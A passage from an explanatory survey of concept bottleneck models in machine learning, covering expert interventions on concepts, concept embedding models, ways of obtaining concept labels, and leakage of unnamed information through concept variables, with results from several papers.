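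| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The X-ray task is a favourable case, since radiologists use the same ten features when they assign the grade. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' rates were about 6.5 points higher. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which overstates how well those two models did on the birds.

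The network in the last row predicts species and concepts side by side from shared layers. It was the most accurate on birds, but changing its concept predictions doesn't change its species prediction, so it doesn't support interventions. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts afterwards by fitting linear probes to the ordinary network. The probes were wrong on about 9% of the bird attributes, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

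In another experiment, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds during training, and any one background is less useful to the encoder for predicting that attribute.

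To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by looking up the true concept values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. One joint model, trained with *λ* = 0.01, got slightly worse when it received the true concept values, because its own no longer matched them well. Unexpectedly, interventions helped less when a simple weighted sum replaced the small neural network that served as label predictor. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this, and it is a drawback for anyone who wants the label predictor to be readable too.

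Interventions also raised accuracy on the bird dataset. The sequential and joint models pass logits to the label predictor, and a logit has no natural "correct" value, so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Passing probabilities instead made interventions on the joint model work better, but raised its error without interventions from 19.9% to 22.4%.

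The bird figures are also optimistic because the simulated expert supplied the typical attributes of the correct species, which nearly identify it. The attribute labels on individual photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its birds the same attributes. To limit how much this revealed about the species, they corrected only the attributes of body parts visible in the photograph. A real birdwatcher would still sometimes misjudge a wing or meet an unusual bird.

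### Which concepts to correct first

Checking all 112 attributes takes an expert much longer than naming the bird. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared rules for choosing which concepts to check. Halving the species error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty, starting with the concepts whose values from the encoder were closest to 0.5. The advantage was smaller when the expert corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty.

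The most uncertain concept may not be the one that most affects the answer. In the example above, suppose the encoder gives 0.40 for the striped chest and 0.45 for the warm colour, which makes the probability of Savannah 0.41. The uncertainty rule would check the colour first. But checking the colour would move the probability only to 0.57 or 0.23, while checking the stripe would move it to 0.70 or 0.24. A rule based on the expected change in the prediction would therefore start with the stripe. Among the usable rules, this one did best on a collection of skin images, though it beat random order by less than the uncertainty rule had on the birds. With 112 concepts it requires 226 runs of the label predictor, which is still a small burden compared with the demand on an expert's attention.

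The weights of a linear label predictor are a poor guide to which concepts to check. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), concepts chosen with a linear model were less useful to check than randomly chosen ones, while a method that looked for interactions between concepts did much better. The weights may be a poor guide partly because the encoder is no more likely to be wrong about a concept with a large weight.

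Corrections can also help on much larger tasks. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment on ImageNet that raised the value of every concept labelled as present in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The change fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. Corrections do little if the concepts have little to do with the label, as happened on two of the image collections in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

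### When the corrector is wrong

Most of these experiments assume that the user's corrections are always right. In the sparrow formula, a user who mistakes a real stripe for a shadow and switches off the stripe concept lowers the probability of Savannah from 0.82 to 0.38, making a correct prediction wrong.

Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks in which researchers can vary the source of the corrections. In one, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts, so the researchers know every true concept value and the rule that connects those values to the type. They can also choose a resolution at which a program can detect the type of mouth but a person can't, so a person asked to correct that concept could only guess. User studies have found that people benefit from correcting concepts only under certain conditions.

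In Skirzyński and colleagues' second benchmark, the task is to determine whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If the encoder has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each concept, the model will reject about 24% of valid boards, since 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24. A model can make fewer errors by withholding its answer when its confidence is low and having a person check a couple of rows, which is much quicker than checking the whole board.

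Mistakes in the training labels do more lasting harm. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy once an expert had corrected every concept. Correcting the concepts could not repair a model trained on noisy labels, and accuracy fell much further when the expert made even slight mistakes. If the label predictor has learned the wrong connection between stripes and species, correcting the stripes concept won't give the right species.

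### When the concepts don't suffice

A strict bottleneck predicts the same label for any two inputs with the same concept values. Suppose the only two concepts are whether a sparrow's chest is striped and whether it is plain-coloured, and 80% of the sparrows with both features are Savannahs. No label predictor can classify more than 80% of these sparrows correctly, because it can't use differences in their beaks or tails.

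*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this limit with a task that divides photographs of faces into 256 classes according to eight yes-or-no attributes, but gives models only six of the eight as concepts. Six attributes, even if predicted perfectly, leave four possible classes, so a model would be right about 25% of the time if those four were equally common. A strict bottleneck with soft values scored 25.1%.

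Sometimes the concepts are sufficient but the label predictor is too simple. In an artificial task called XOR, the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum can represent this rule, so a bottleneck with a linear label predictor did little better than chance. A more flexible label predictor would solve XOR, but no label predictor could recover the two missing facial attributes.

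One remedy for missing concepts is a side channel. The label predictor receives the concepts *c* and unnamed values *z* that a network computes from the input, and the model outputs *f*(*c*, *z*). The unnamed values can supply information the concepts leave out, but nothing prevents them from duplicating the concepts. Suppose the sparrow formula has an added term *z* that also reflects how striped the chest looks, and *z* is −2.5 for a badly lit bird. The score starts at −3.0, a 5% probability of Savannah. Correcting the stripe concept raises the score to −1.0, or 27%, but the model still predicts Le Conte's because *z* still contains the mistake.

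Koh and colleagues foresaw this difficulty, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed it. Their side-channel models were accurate but hardly responded to interventions, and became less accurate than strict bottlenecks once an expert had corrected several concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), citing earlier studies, notes that the problem is worse when the input is noisy. An expert can correct the concepts but not the information that bypasses them.

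One response is to remove concept information from the side channel during training. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that does this with an adversarial penalty. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) instead let corrections spread into the side channel. Their model learns how the concepts and unnamed values vary together, treating them as jointly Gaussian. If the stripe value has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with an unnamed value, raising the stripe value by 2 raises the expected unnamed value by 1.6. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models when concepts are missing, and that interventions still work. However, users can't inspect what a correction has changed in the side channel, because the values there have no names.

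### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own remedy is to give each concept more room. A concept embedding model represents a concept by a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single value. For each concept *i*, the encoder computes two vectors from the photograph, *c*ᵢ⁺ for the concept being present and *c*ᵢ⁻ for its being absent. A scoring function estimates from both vectors the probability *p*ᵢ that the concept is present, and the model mixes them:

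*c*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ⁻.

The label predictor, a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. With 16 numbers per concept, CUB's 112 attributes become 1,792 inputs. Training minimises the label error plus a weighted concept error, as in a joint bottleneck.

To intervene, the user sets *p*ᵢ to 1 or 0. Suppose that for one photograph the "striped chest" vectors are (2, 1) for present and (0, −1) for absent, and that the model estimates the probability of a stripe as 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, −0.8). If the user confirms the stripe, the mixture becomes (2, 1), and the label predictor uses it to compute a new answer. During training, RandInt replaces each estimated probability with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the model learns to use corrected concepts.

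The comparison below shows the percentage accuracy of models with similar capacity. In the Dot task, the model must decide whether two arrows point in broadly the same direction, but the concepts only describe how each arrow relates to a fixed reference arrow.

| Task | Ordinary network | Strict bottleneck, soft values | With side channel | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
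| Dot | 97.6 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces | 26.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Concept embeddings matched or beat the ordinary network on the photographs and came within half a point of it on the artificial tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that their design overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The bird result is weaker support for this than it seems. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which had a different architecture, classified 82.5% of CUB's test photographs correctly, and their joint bottleneck classified 80.1% correctly. Both figures are above the 77.1% in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that embeddings help when the underlying network stays the same, but not that they match the best opaque classifier.

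The embeddings responded to interventions far better than the side-channel models. On the face images, where concepts were missing, they also gained more than strict bottlenecks. On the bird images, strict bottlenecks generally gained more from correct interventions, but their accuracy fell faster when the simulated expert made mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise found on CUB that embeddings gained less from true concept values than an ordinary concept bottleneck.

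Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present the tolerance of mistakes as an advantage, because experts will sometimes be wrong. They suggest that even the "wrong" vector carries information useful for the task. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* treats the same tolerance as a warning, since a model that bypasses its concepts will also react weakly to mistakes in setting them. Both interpretations fit the evidence. If a user switches "striped chest" off by mistake and the model still answers "Savannah", the mistake did no harm, but the answer must have depended on something other than whether the chest is striped.

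The two vectors differ from one photograph to the next, so they can carry much more information than whether the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that birds of the same type had similar vectors for "has white wings". They regard this as a richer representation of the concept, while later work on leakage treats such extra information as a problem. They also say that all information in their model flows through the concepts, but *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) classes models that use an embedding predicted from the input as side-channel models. The disagreement is about whether a vector counts as the concept when only one number derived from it has a name.

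Another option is to make the concepts more expressive. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) argue in *Relational Bottleneck Models* that isolated concepts such as "cat" and "branch" omit how things relate. In their system, a vision-language model writes down relations, such as a cat standing on a branch, and then answers from these relations alone. This lets the bottleneck hold more information while keeping it strict.

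### What the design guarantees

The structure *f*(*g*(*x*)) guarantees that the label depends on the input only through the concept variables. If the label predictor *f* is a weighted sum, the user can also calculate in advance how correcting any concept will change the output. If *f* is a neural network, as in Koh and colleagues' main X-ray models, the user can correct a concept and see the result, but how the network turns the ten concepts into a grade is opaque.

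The design doesn't guarantee that the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose that most striped sparrows in the training photographs stand on grass, and the encoder has learned to detect grass instead of stripes. The "striped chest" variable still determines the label as the formula specifies, and correcting it still has the calculated effect. But the explanation "Savannah, because of the striped chest" is false, because the variable is responding to the grass.

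High concept accuracy is evidence for the second claim, and Koh and colleagues use it that way. They add that a test set can contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so an encoder that relies on grass could score well on both. Joint training with a small *λ* is also risky because it rewards concept values that help predict the species even when they describe the stripe badly.

The encoder itself usually remains opaque. The University of Cambridge's lecture slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) list this among the open problems of concept bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had to use post-hoc explanation, applying integrated gradients and other saliency methods to find out which parts of the knee X-rays and bird images an encoder relies on.

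## Where the concepts come from

Training a concept encoder requires a list of concepts and examples labelled with them. Both can come from experts, a language or vision-language model, a network that already performs the task, or a large collection of text. A list written in advance contains things people understand, but it may leave out something the task requires, as the list of six facial attributes did when the classes depended on eight. Patterns taken from a trained network are likely to be useful for the task but may not match anything a person would recognise.

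### Labels from experts

Experts can write the list of concepts themselves and then mark which ones are present in each example. Engineers Ireland gives "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as examples of concepts a clinician might suggest for detecting melanoma. Other clinicians will understand these terms, and the labels specify exactly what the encoder should learn.

The main drawback is the time labelling takes. Checking 112 attributes in each of CUB's 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements, or more than 1,800 hours at five seconds each. Labelling each of the 200 species once takes only 22,400 judgements, or about 31 hours. Koh and colleagues, like many later researchers, used labels that are the same for every photograph of a species.

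These labels are wrong for some photographs, and they make concept accuracy a poor test of the encoder. If every Savannah sparrow has the same 112 labels, an encoder could recognise the species by any means, output that species' attributes, and score 100% without detecting any of those attributes in the photograph. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weaker evidence that the encoder detects the concepts than it would be on a dataset whose labels describe individual photographs.

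Experts can also leave things out. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow partly by its posture without thinking to list it.

### Concepts proposed by a model

Label-free concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2023, need no expert labels for their concepts. To build one for sparrows, engineers prompt a large language model for features that help identify each species, such as "a striped chest" or "a short tail". A program then removes phrases that are too long, nearly repeat one another or reveal the name of the species.

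Next, CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores every photograph against every remaining phrase. CLIP converts each photograph and each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Engineers train the concept encoder to reproduce these scores. Finally, they fit a sparse linear predictor from the concepts to the species. It gives most concepts a weight of zero, so each prediction depends on few enough concepts for a person to read.

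Using a language model to propose concepts takes some computing time but almost no human labour. However, the model works from the species' names, without seeing the photographs. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bird classifiers with concepts about where a species breeds or what it eats, which nobody can check in a photograph.

The scores can be wrong even when the list is good. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares human annotators' labels with those that three vision-language models gave using the same concept lists. On CUB, Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, reached 97% precision (the share of its labels that were correct) and 90% recall (the share of correct labels that it found). CLIP reached 53% precision and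 58% recall.

The results were worse on other images. On photographs of celebrities, the best of the three models had a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, at 32%. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures were too unlike the models' training data, since the models can surely recognise a red ball in an ordinary photograph. Some apparent errors on CUB may be correct answers, because the labels describe the species rather than what is visible in each photograph. For example, a model disagrees with the label if it reports no stripe on a sparrow seen from behind.

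A second study, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a few expert labels could repair such concepts. CLIP computes an embedding for every photograph, and experts label the concepts in a few photographs. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the concepts in each remaining photograph from its neighbours, the labelled photographs with nearby embeddings. The influence of a neighbour at distance *d* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*ρ*²), where *ρ* is a length learned from the data. A neighbour at distance *ρ* has 0.61 times the influence of an identical photograph, and one at 3*ρ* has only 0.01 times. The Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, so the experts can focus on the concepts with the most uncertain estimates.

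The table compares this method with full expert labelling, a label-free model and VLG-CBM, which uses labels from Grounding DINO. Each cell gives the F1 score for concepts, then the F1 score for the final label. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Images | Experts label everything | Label-free | VLG-CBM | Experts label 340 images, CLIP embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
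| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| Faces | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.91 / 0.99 |

About 20% of the concept labels for birds are "present", and the score averages performance on "present" and "absent", so a detector that always answered "absent" would score about 0.44. The label-free model scored only slightly higher, at 0.48, yet it identified species almost as well as the model trained on expert labels. In the 2025 experiments, which gave nearly the same species score, the label-free model's underlying network had already been trained on CUB. Its concept scores could therefore help identify species even if they had little to do with the concepts they were named after. A developer who checked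 only the final accuracy would not notice that the model detected concepts poorly.

Labelling 340 images improved the concepts on all four datasets. That is 7% of the training images for birds and less than 1% for shapes. The estimated probabilities also became more reliable: a concept rated 70% likely was present about 70% of the time. The higher species score on birds may not come from the labels alone, because the fully supervised model used a different image network. Linear probes trained on the same embeddings and the same number of labelled images are a fairer comparison. Debole and colleagues tested two kinds of embedding on each dataset, and their method detected concepts better than the probes in six of the eight cases and about equally well in the other two. For many projects, a few hundred careful labels may therefore help more than a longer list of machine-generated concepts.

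Cagliyan and colleagues' caption bottleneck model takes its concepts from captions rather than a fixed list. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each photograph, usually five. A program replaces any class name or broader group name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then scores the possible labels for each caption and averages the scores across captions. To find the phrases that mattered, a program deletes each candidate phrase from its caption and measures how far the score for the correct label falls. It also groups similar phrases into concepts.

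This model classified 76.9% of CUB's photographs correctly. Cagliyan and colleagues list 58.6% for a label-free model with an older image network, and up to 86.7% for bottleneck models with newer ones. On a collection of flower photographs, the caption model reached 84.2%, compared with 94.4% for the label-free model, perhaps because the differences between similar flowers are hard to put into words. The captions are readable, but the text classifier is an opaque network, so a reader can't work out by hand why a caption leads to a particular label.

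In a test of interventions, adding one phrase to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the added phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the correct class, whether or not it was visible in the photograph. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to its captions, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by correcting a mistaken description.

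### Concepts taken from a trained network

A concept activation vector is a direction in a trained network's activations that corresponds to a named concept. To find one for striped chests in a bird classifier, a researcher collects photographs of birds with and without striped chests, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector *v* is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

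A photograph with activations *h* has a stripe score of *v* · *h*. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (3, 1), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers can also use *v* to test whether the network's output is sensitive to stripes. If the gradient of the Savannah score with respect to the activations is (2, −1), its dot product with *v* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in the stripe direction raises the Savannah score at a rate of 0.4 per unit. As a post-hoc explanation, researchers can calculate this rate for every Savannah photograph and report how often it is positive.

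A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a new classifier built from the vectors. It computes a score for each concept from the network's activations and feeds the scores to a sparse linear predictor. Although it is called post-hoc, it passes Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic interpretability, as Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model did.

This approach needs labelled examples for each concept, but far fewer than labelling a whole dataset would require. With CLIP it may need none, because engineers can use the embedding of a phrase such as "striped chest" as the concept vector. Cagliyan and colleagues list 58.8% accuracy on CUB for a post-hoc bottleneck. A typical error comes from the choice of examples. If all the striped birds in them stand on grass, the vector may point towards grass.

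Concept-based model extraction (CME) also starts with a trained network and some labelled concepts. For each concept, it finds the layer whose activations predict the concept best and trains a small classifier on them. It then fits a readable model, such as a decision tree, to predict the network's outputs from those concepts. As long as the network stays in use, the readable model is only a surrogate, and matching the network's outputs closely doesn't show that the network uses those concepts. If no layer predicts a concept well, the network may never have learned it.

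Concept vectors, post-hoc bottlenecks and CME all require someone to choose the concepts first. The discover-then-name method instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in CLIP's activations, matches each feature to the closest word in a large vocabulary, and trains a linear predictor on the features. Nobody has to guess in advance which concepts the task needs, but users can't request a particular concept, and the closest available word may be too general or wrong. It is also hard to measure how often the names are wrong, because no expert has labelled photographs for features that nobody had named before. Debole and colleagues therefore left such methods out of their comparison.

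*Concepts from Representations* (2026) improves the naming step by using a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to summarise the photographs that activate each feature most strongly. Another language model then scores the candidates, and the program discards any that describe the background, are not visible or don't help to distinguish the classes. This filtering is sensible for someone building a new classifier, but it could hide the most important finding from someone investigating the original network, which may rely on a feature that responds to grass in the background.

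Engineers Ireland describes a related method by Antonio De Santis of the Polytechnic University of Milan and colleagues there and at MIT. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from a network trained for the task. A multimodal language model then names these features, which serve as the concepts, and labels images by whether each concept is present. The researchers use those labels to train a concept layer and allow at most five concepts per prediction, partly to keep out unwanted information.

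*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes the same steps in more detail. The language model labels up to 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, guided by the concept's name and the 25 images that most strongly activate the original feature. Engineers then train the concept layer on top of the frozen network, followed by a sparse linear classifier.

The final concept detector therefore learns from the language model's labels, not from the autoencoder's feature. This makes the "striped chest" variable more likely to respond to striped chests. But if the original feature responded to something slightly different, such as any streaky texture, the new detector no longer measures what the network had learned. The method prioritizes concepts that are meaningful to people and may lose some of the network's information.

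According to Engineers Ireland, the method, which takes its concepts from the network, was more accurate than other leading concept bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions. De Santis acknowledges that opaque models still outperform it but does not say by how much.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reduce the number of concepts a person has to check. A sparse autoencoder may supply thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any one task. AnyBottle builds a small bottleneck one concept at a time, guided by an opaque teacher model that performs the same task. In each round, it finds the examples on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, then looks for features in the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.

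It scores each candidate by how well its activity matches the remaining differences. For a single output, the score is |*c* · *R*|/‖*c*‖, where *R* lists the differences and *c* lists the candidate's activations on the same examples. Suppose the differences on four photographs are (−1, −1, 1, 1). A feature active only on the last two, (0, 0, 1, 1), scores 2/√2, or about 1.4. A feature equally active on all four scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish the photographs where the bottleneck is too high from those where it is too low.

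Once the set is complete, AnyBottle trains a linear predictor that can stop early. During training, AnyBottle repeatedly switches off every concept after a random point in the selection order, so the predictor learns to work with only the first few. In one example, the model recognised a gorilla with over 90% confidence from two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

On six image datasets, AnyBottle matched its teacher's accuracy or came within about two percentage points of it. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the full set of features. The exception was the skin lesion dataset, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of the bottleneck's own full accuracy. On news articles, it reached roughly 90% accuracy with about 94 concepts, the same accuracy as a probe with over 31,000.

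Using a teacher makes the selection efficient, but the bottleneck can inherit the teacher's faults. If the teacher identifies a bird by the grass, AnyBottle will look for a grass feature. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the selected concepts, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. AnyBottle's small size makes this check easier but does not guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. The researchers use an automated agent to propose names and leave human checking of those names to future work.

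### A concept library built from text

A language model needs a much broader list than a bird classifier. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built theirs, Atlas, from a sample of the documents they intended to train a model on. They considered features from sparse autoencoders, but objected that these might not be meaningful to people or match the topics in the new model's training data. An existing dictionary of 40,000 common words was also unsuitable, because single words can't express ideas such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks".

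The source data was 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers. Because a long document may cover several unrelated subjects, a program divided the documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, then tagged each chunk by filling in a form with fields such as topic, purpose and tone. For a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, the tags included "video-games", "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral".

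This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many were near-duplicates, which Madsen and colleagues accepted because later steps could merge repeated tags but could not recover ideas the tagging had missed. They converted each tag into an embedding and grouped the embeddings into 80,000 clusters. They used *k*-means, which repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres and moves each centre to the average of its items. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster.

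The language model scored the tags in each cluster for coherence, and a program removed about 17,000 clusters that scored too low. The model then used 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster to write a name and a one-sentence description for it. Several rounds of merging similar clusters left just over 33,000 concepts. About 38% of them belong to science and 8% to medicine, which reflects the contents of the sample. A subject that rarely appears in the sample will have few concepts, however important it is to a particular user.

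The 44 million chunks are only about 0.4% of the training collection, and running a large language model on all of it would have been very expensive. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks that already had concept labels. The annotator converts a chunk into an embedding and compares it with a learned embedding for each concept. The labels list only the concepts found in a chunk, and the tagging may have missed some. Training therefore doesn't treat a missing label as proof that a concept is absent, but it does penalise the annotator for being too confident that an unlabelled concept is present. The annotator then labelled about 11 billion chunks, containing 1.5 trillion tokens, which Guide Labs used to train Steerling-8B.

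Labels became less accurate at the last step, when the annotator predicted concepts for new chunks. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions 2.94. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 or more as a success, which means the concept is at least minimally present. On smaller samples from the earlier steps, people gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

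These scores can't show whether people recognise the concepts, because a language model may give a fluent name to a cluster that makes no sense. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study in two phases. For each concept *c*, they listed the words *w* with the highest lift:

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*)/*P*(*w*).

A word's lift for a concept is how often it appears in chunks labelled with that concept, divided by how often it appears in all chunks. If "altar" appears in 2% of the chunks about church architecture and 0.01% of all chunks, its lift is 200.

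In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts from different subjects. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed one recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a rating of 4 or 5, 27% gave a 3, and 17% gave a 1 or 2.

In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from.

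| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately vague phrase | 1.62 |

The low scores for the wrong names show that the raters did not simply approve anything plausible. The Atlas names also scored higher than the human ones, but the comparison was uneven because people saw only the word list before writing their names, while the language model had seen dozens of tags from the cluster. The study is reasonable evidence that the names describe real themes in the text, although it covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the library's concepts. It did not test whether the annotator attaches those names to the right passages, which matters because Steerling-8B learned its concepts from the annotator's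 labels.

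## Leakage: concepts that carry more than their names say

Leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information that its name doesn't describe and the model uses that information. For example, a variable called "striped chest" may also contain clues about the bird's size, surroundings or species. This can happen even when the labels are accurate and the names are sensible.

### Telling two striped birds apart by their stripes

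Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped chests. Suppose engineers jointly train a concept bottleneck model to distinguish them, with "striped chest" as its only concept. If the model used only the presence of stripes, it couldn't tell the species apart, and its accuracy would be 50% if they were equally common. But the encoder can output 0.9 for every Savannah sparrow and 0.8 for every song sparrow, and the label predictor can output "Savannah" for values above 0.85 and "song sparrow" for values below it. The model then classifies every bird correctly and also correctly predicts that each has a striped chest.

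Rounding the concept values exposes the leak. Both become 1, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish the birds and accuracy falls to 50%. The same happens when a user correctly confirms a stripe by setting the value to 1, because the model then predicts "Savannah" for every bird.

Joint training favors this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, values of 0.9 and 0.8 give an average concept error of 0.16. Guessing the species gives a label error of 0.69, which a sufficiently steep label predictor can reduce almost to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total error even when the concept error counts in full (*λ* = 1). Increasing *λ* may only push the two values closer together, for example to 0.99 and 0.98.

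An inaccurate concept is a different fault from leakage. In Bogani and colleagues' example, the encoder misses a real stripe, and correcting the concept gives the right species. In the leaky model, the concept is already right, and correcting it harms the prediction. The two faults can occur together, as when a stripe variable responds partly to grass. Debole and colleagues measure concept accuracy separately from disentanglement, the degree to which concepts are free of unwanted information about one another. They note that improving accuracy does not always improve disentanglement.

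Incompleteness is a fault in the concept list, whatever model uses it. "Striped chest" alone can't separate these two sparrows. Leakage can therefore improve accuracy, but an independently trained model with the same list would have to guess between them.

The sparrow model hides extra information under the name "striped chest", but a model can also carry such information openly, in a side channel with no concept's name. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe generative models that have such a channel beside the known concepts and are trained with a penalty for duplicating those concepts in the channel. Users can tell from the design that something unnamed contributes to the output, and they can measure how much.

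### The discovery

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced leakage to soft concept values. A number between 0 and 1 can encode much more than a yes or a no, and they found that trained encoders use some of that capacity for additional information, which can make the label predictor harder to interpret.

In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained each model with only one of the ten concepts and compared it with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. If a model's concept variable carries only the named concept, the model should do no better than the oracle. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade.

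| Model | With one concept (range over the ten) | With all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models had lower error than the oracle on every concept. The largest difference was on the tenth, where the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. An error of 0.44 matched that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, so a single variable named after one feature of the knee carried about as much information about the grade as an unrestricted network could extract from the X-ray.

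Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that sequential and independent models perform much like the oracle because their encoders are not trained to predict the grade. That is broadly right, but the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and tied with it on the tenth. The values from their encoders may reflect severity more finely than the radiologists' scores do. If so, a label predictor trained on those values could learn to use that extra detail.

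Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for bird models. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because the independent model's maps had the same problem and an encoder can predict CUB's species-wide labels by recognising the species from any part of the bird. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

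### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

A soft value can carry information about the label even when the concept itself carries none. Suppose engineers give the sparrow model the concept "webbed feet". No sparrow has them, so the true value is 0 in every photograph and gives no information about the species. But if the encoder outputs 0.02 for Savannahs and 0.01 for song sparrows, the label predictor can use the difference to separate the species, even though the encoder is almost perfectly accurate on the concept.

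Random concepts can also support accurate predictions if there are enough of them. Suppose a network encodes each photograph as two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the species depends only on *h*₁. Engineers choose two arbitrary combinations,

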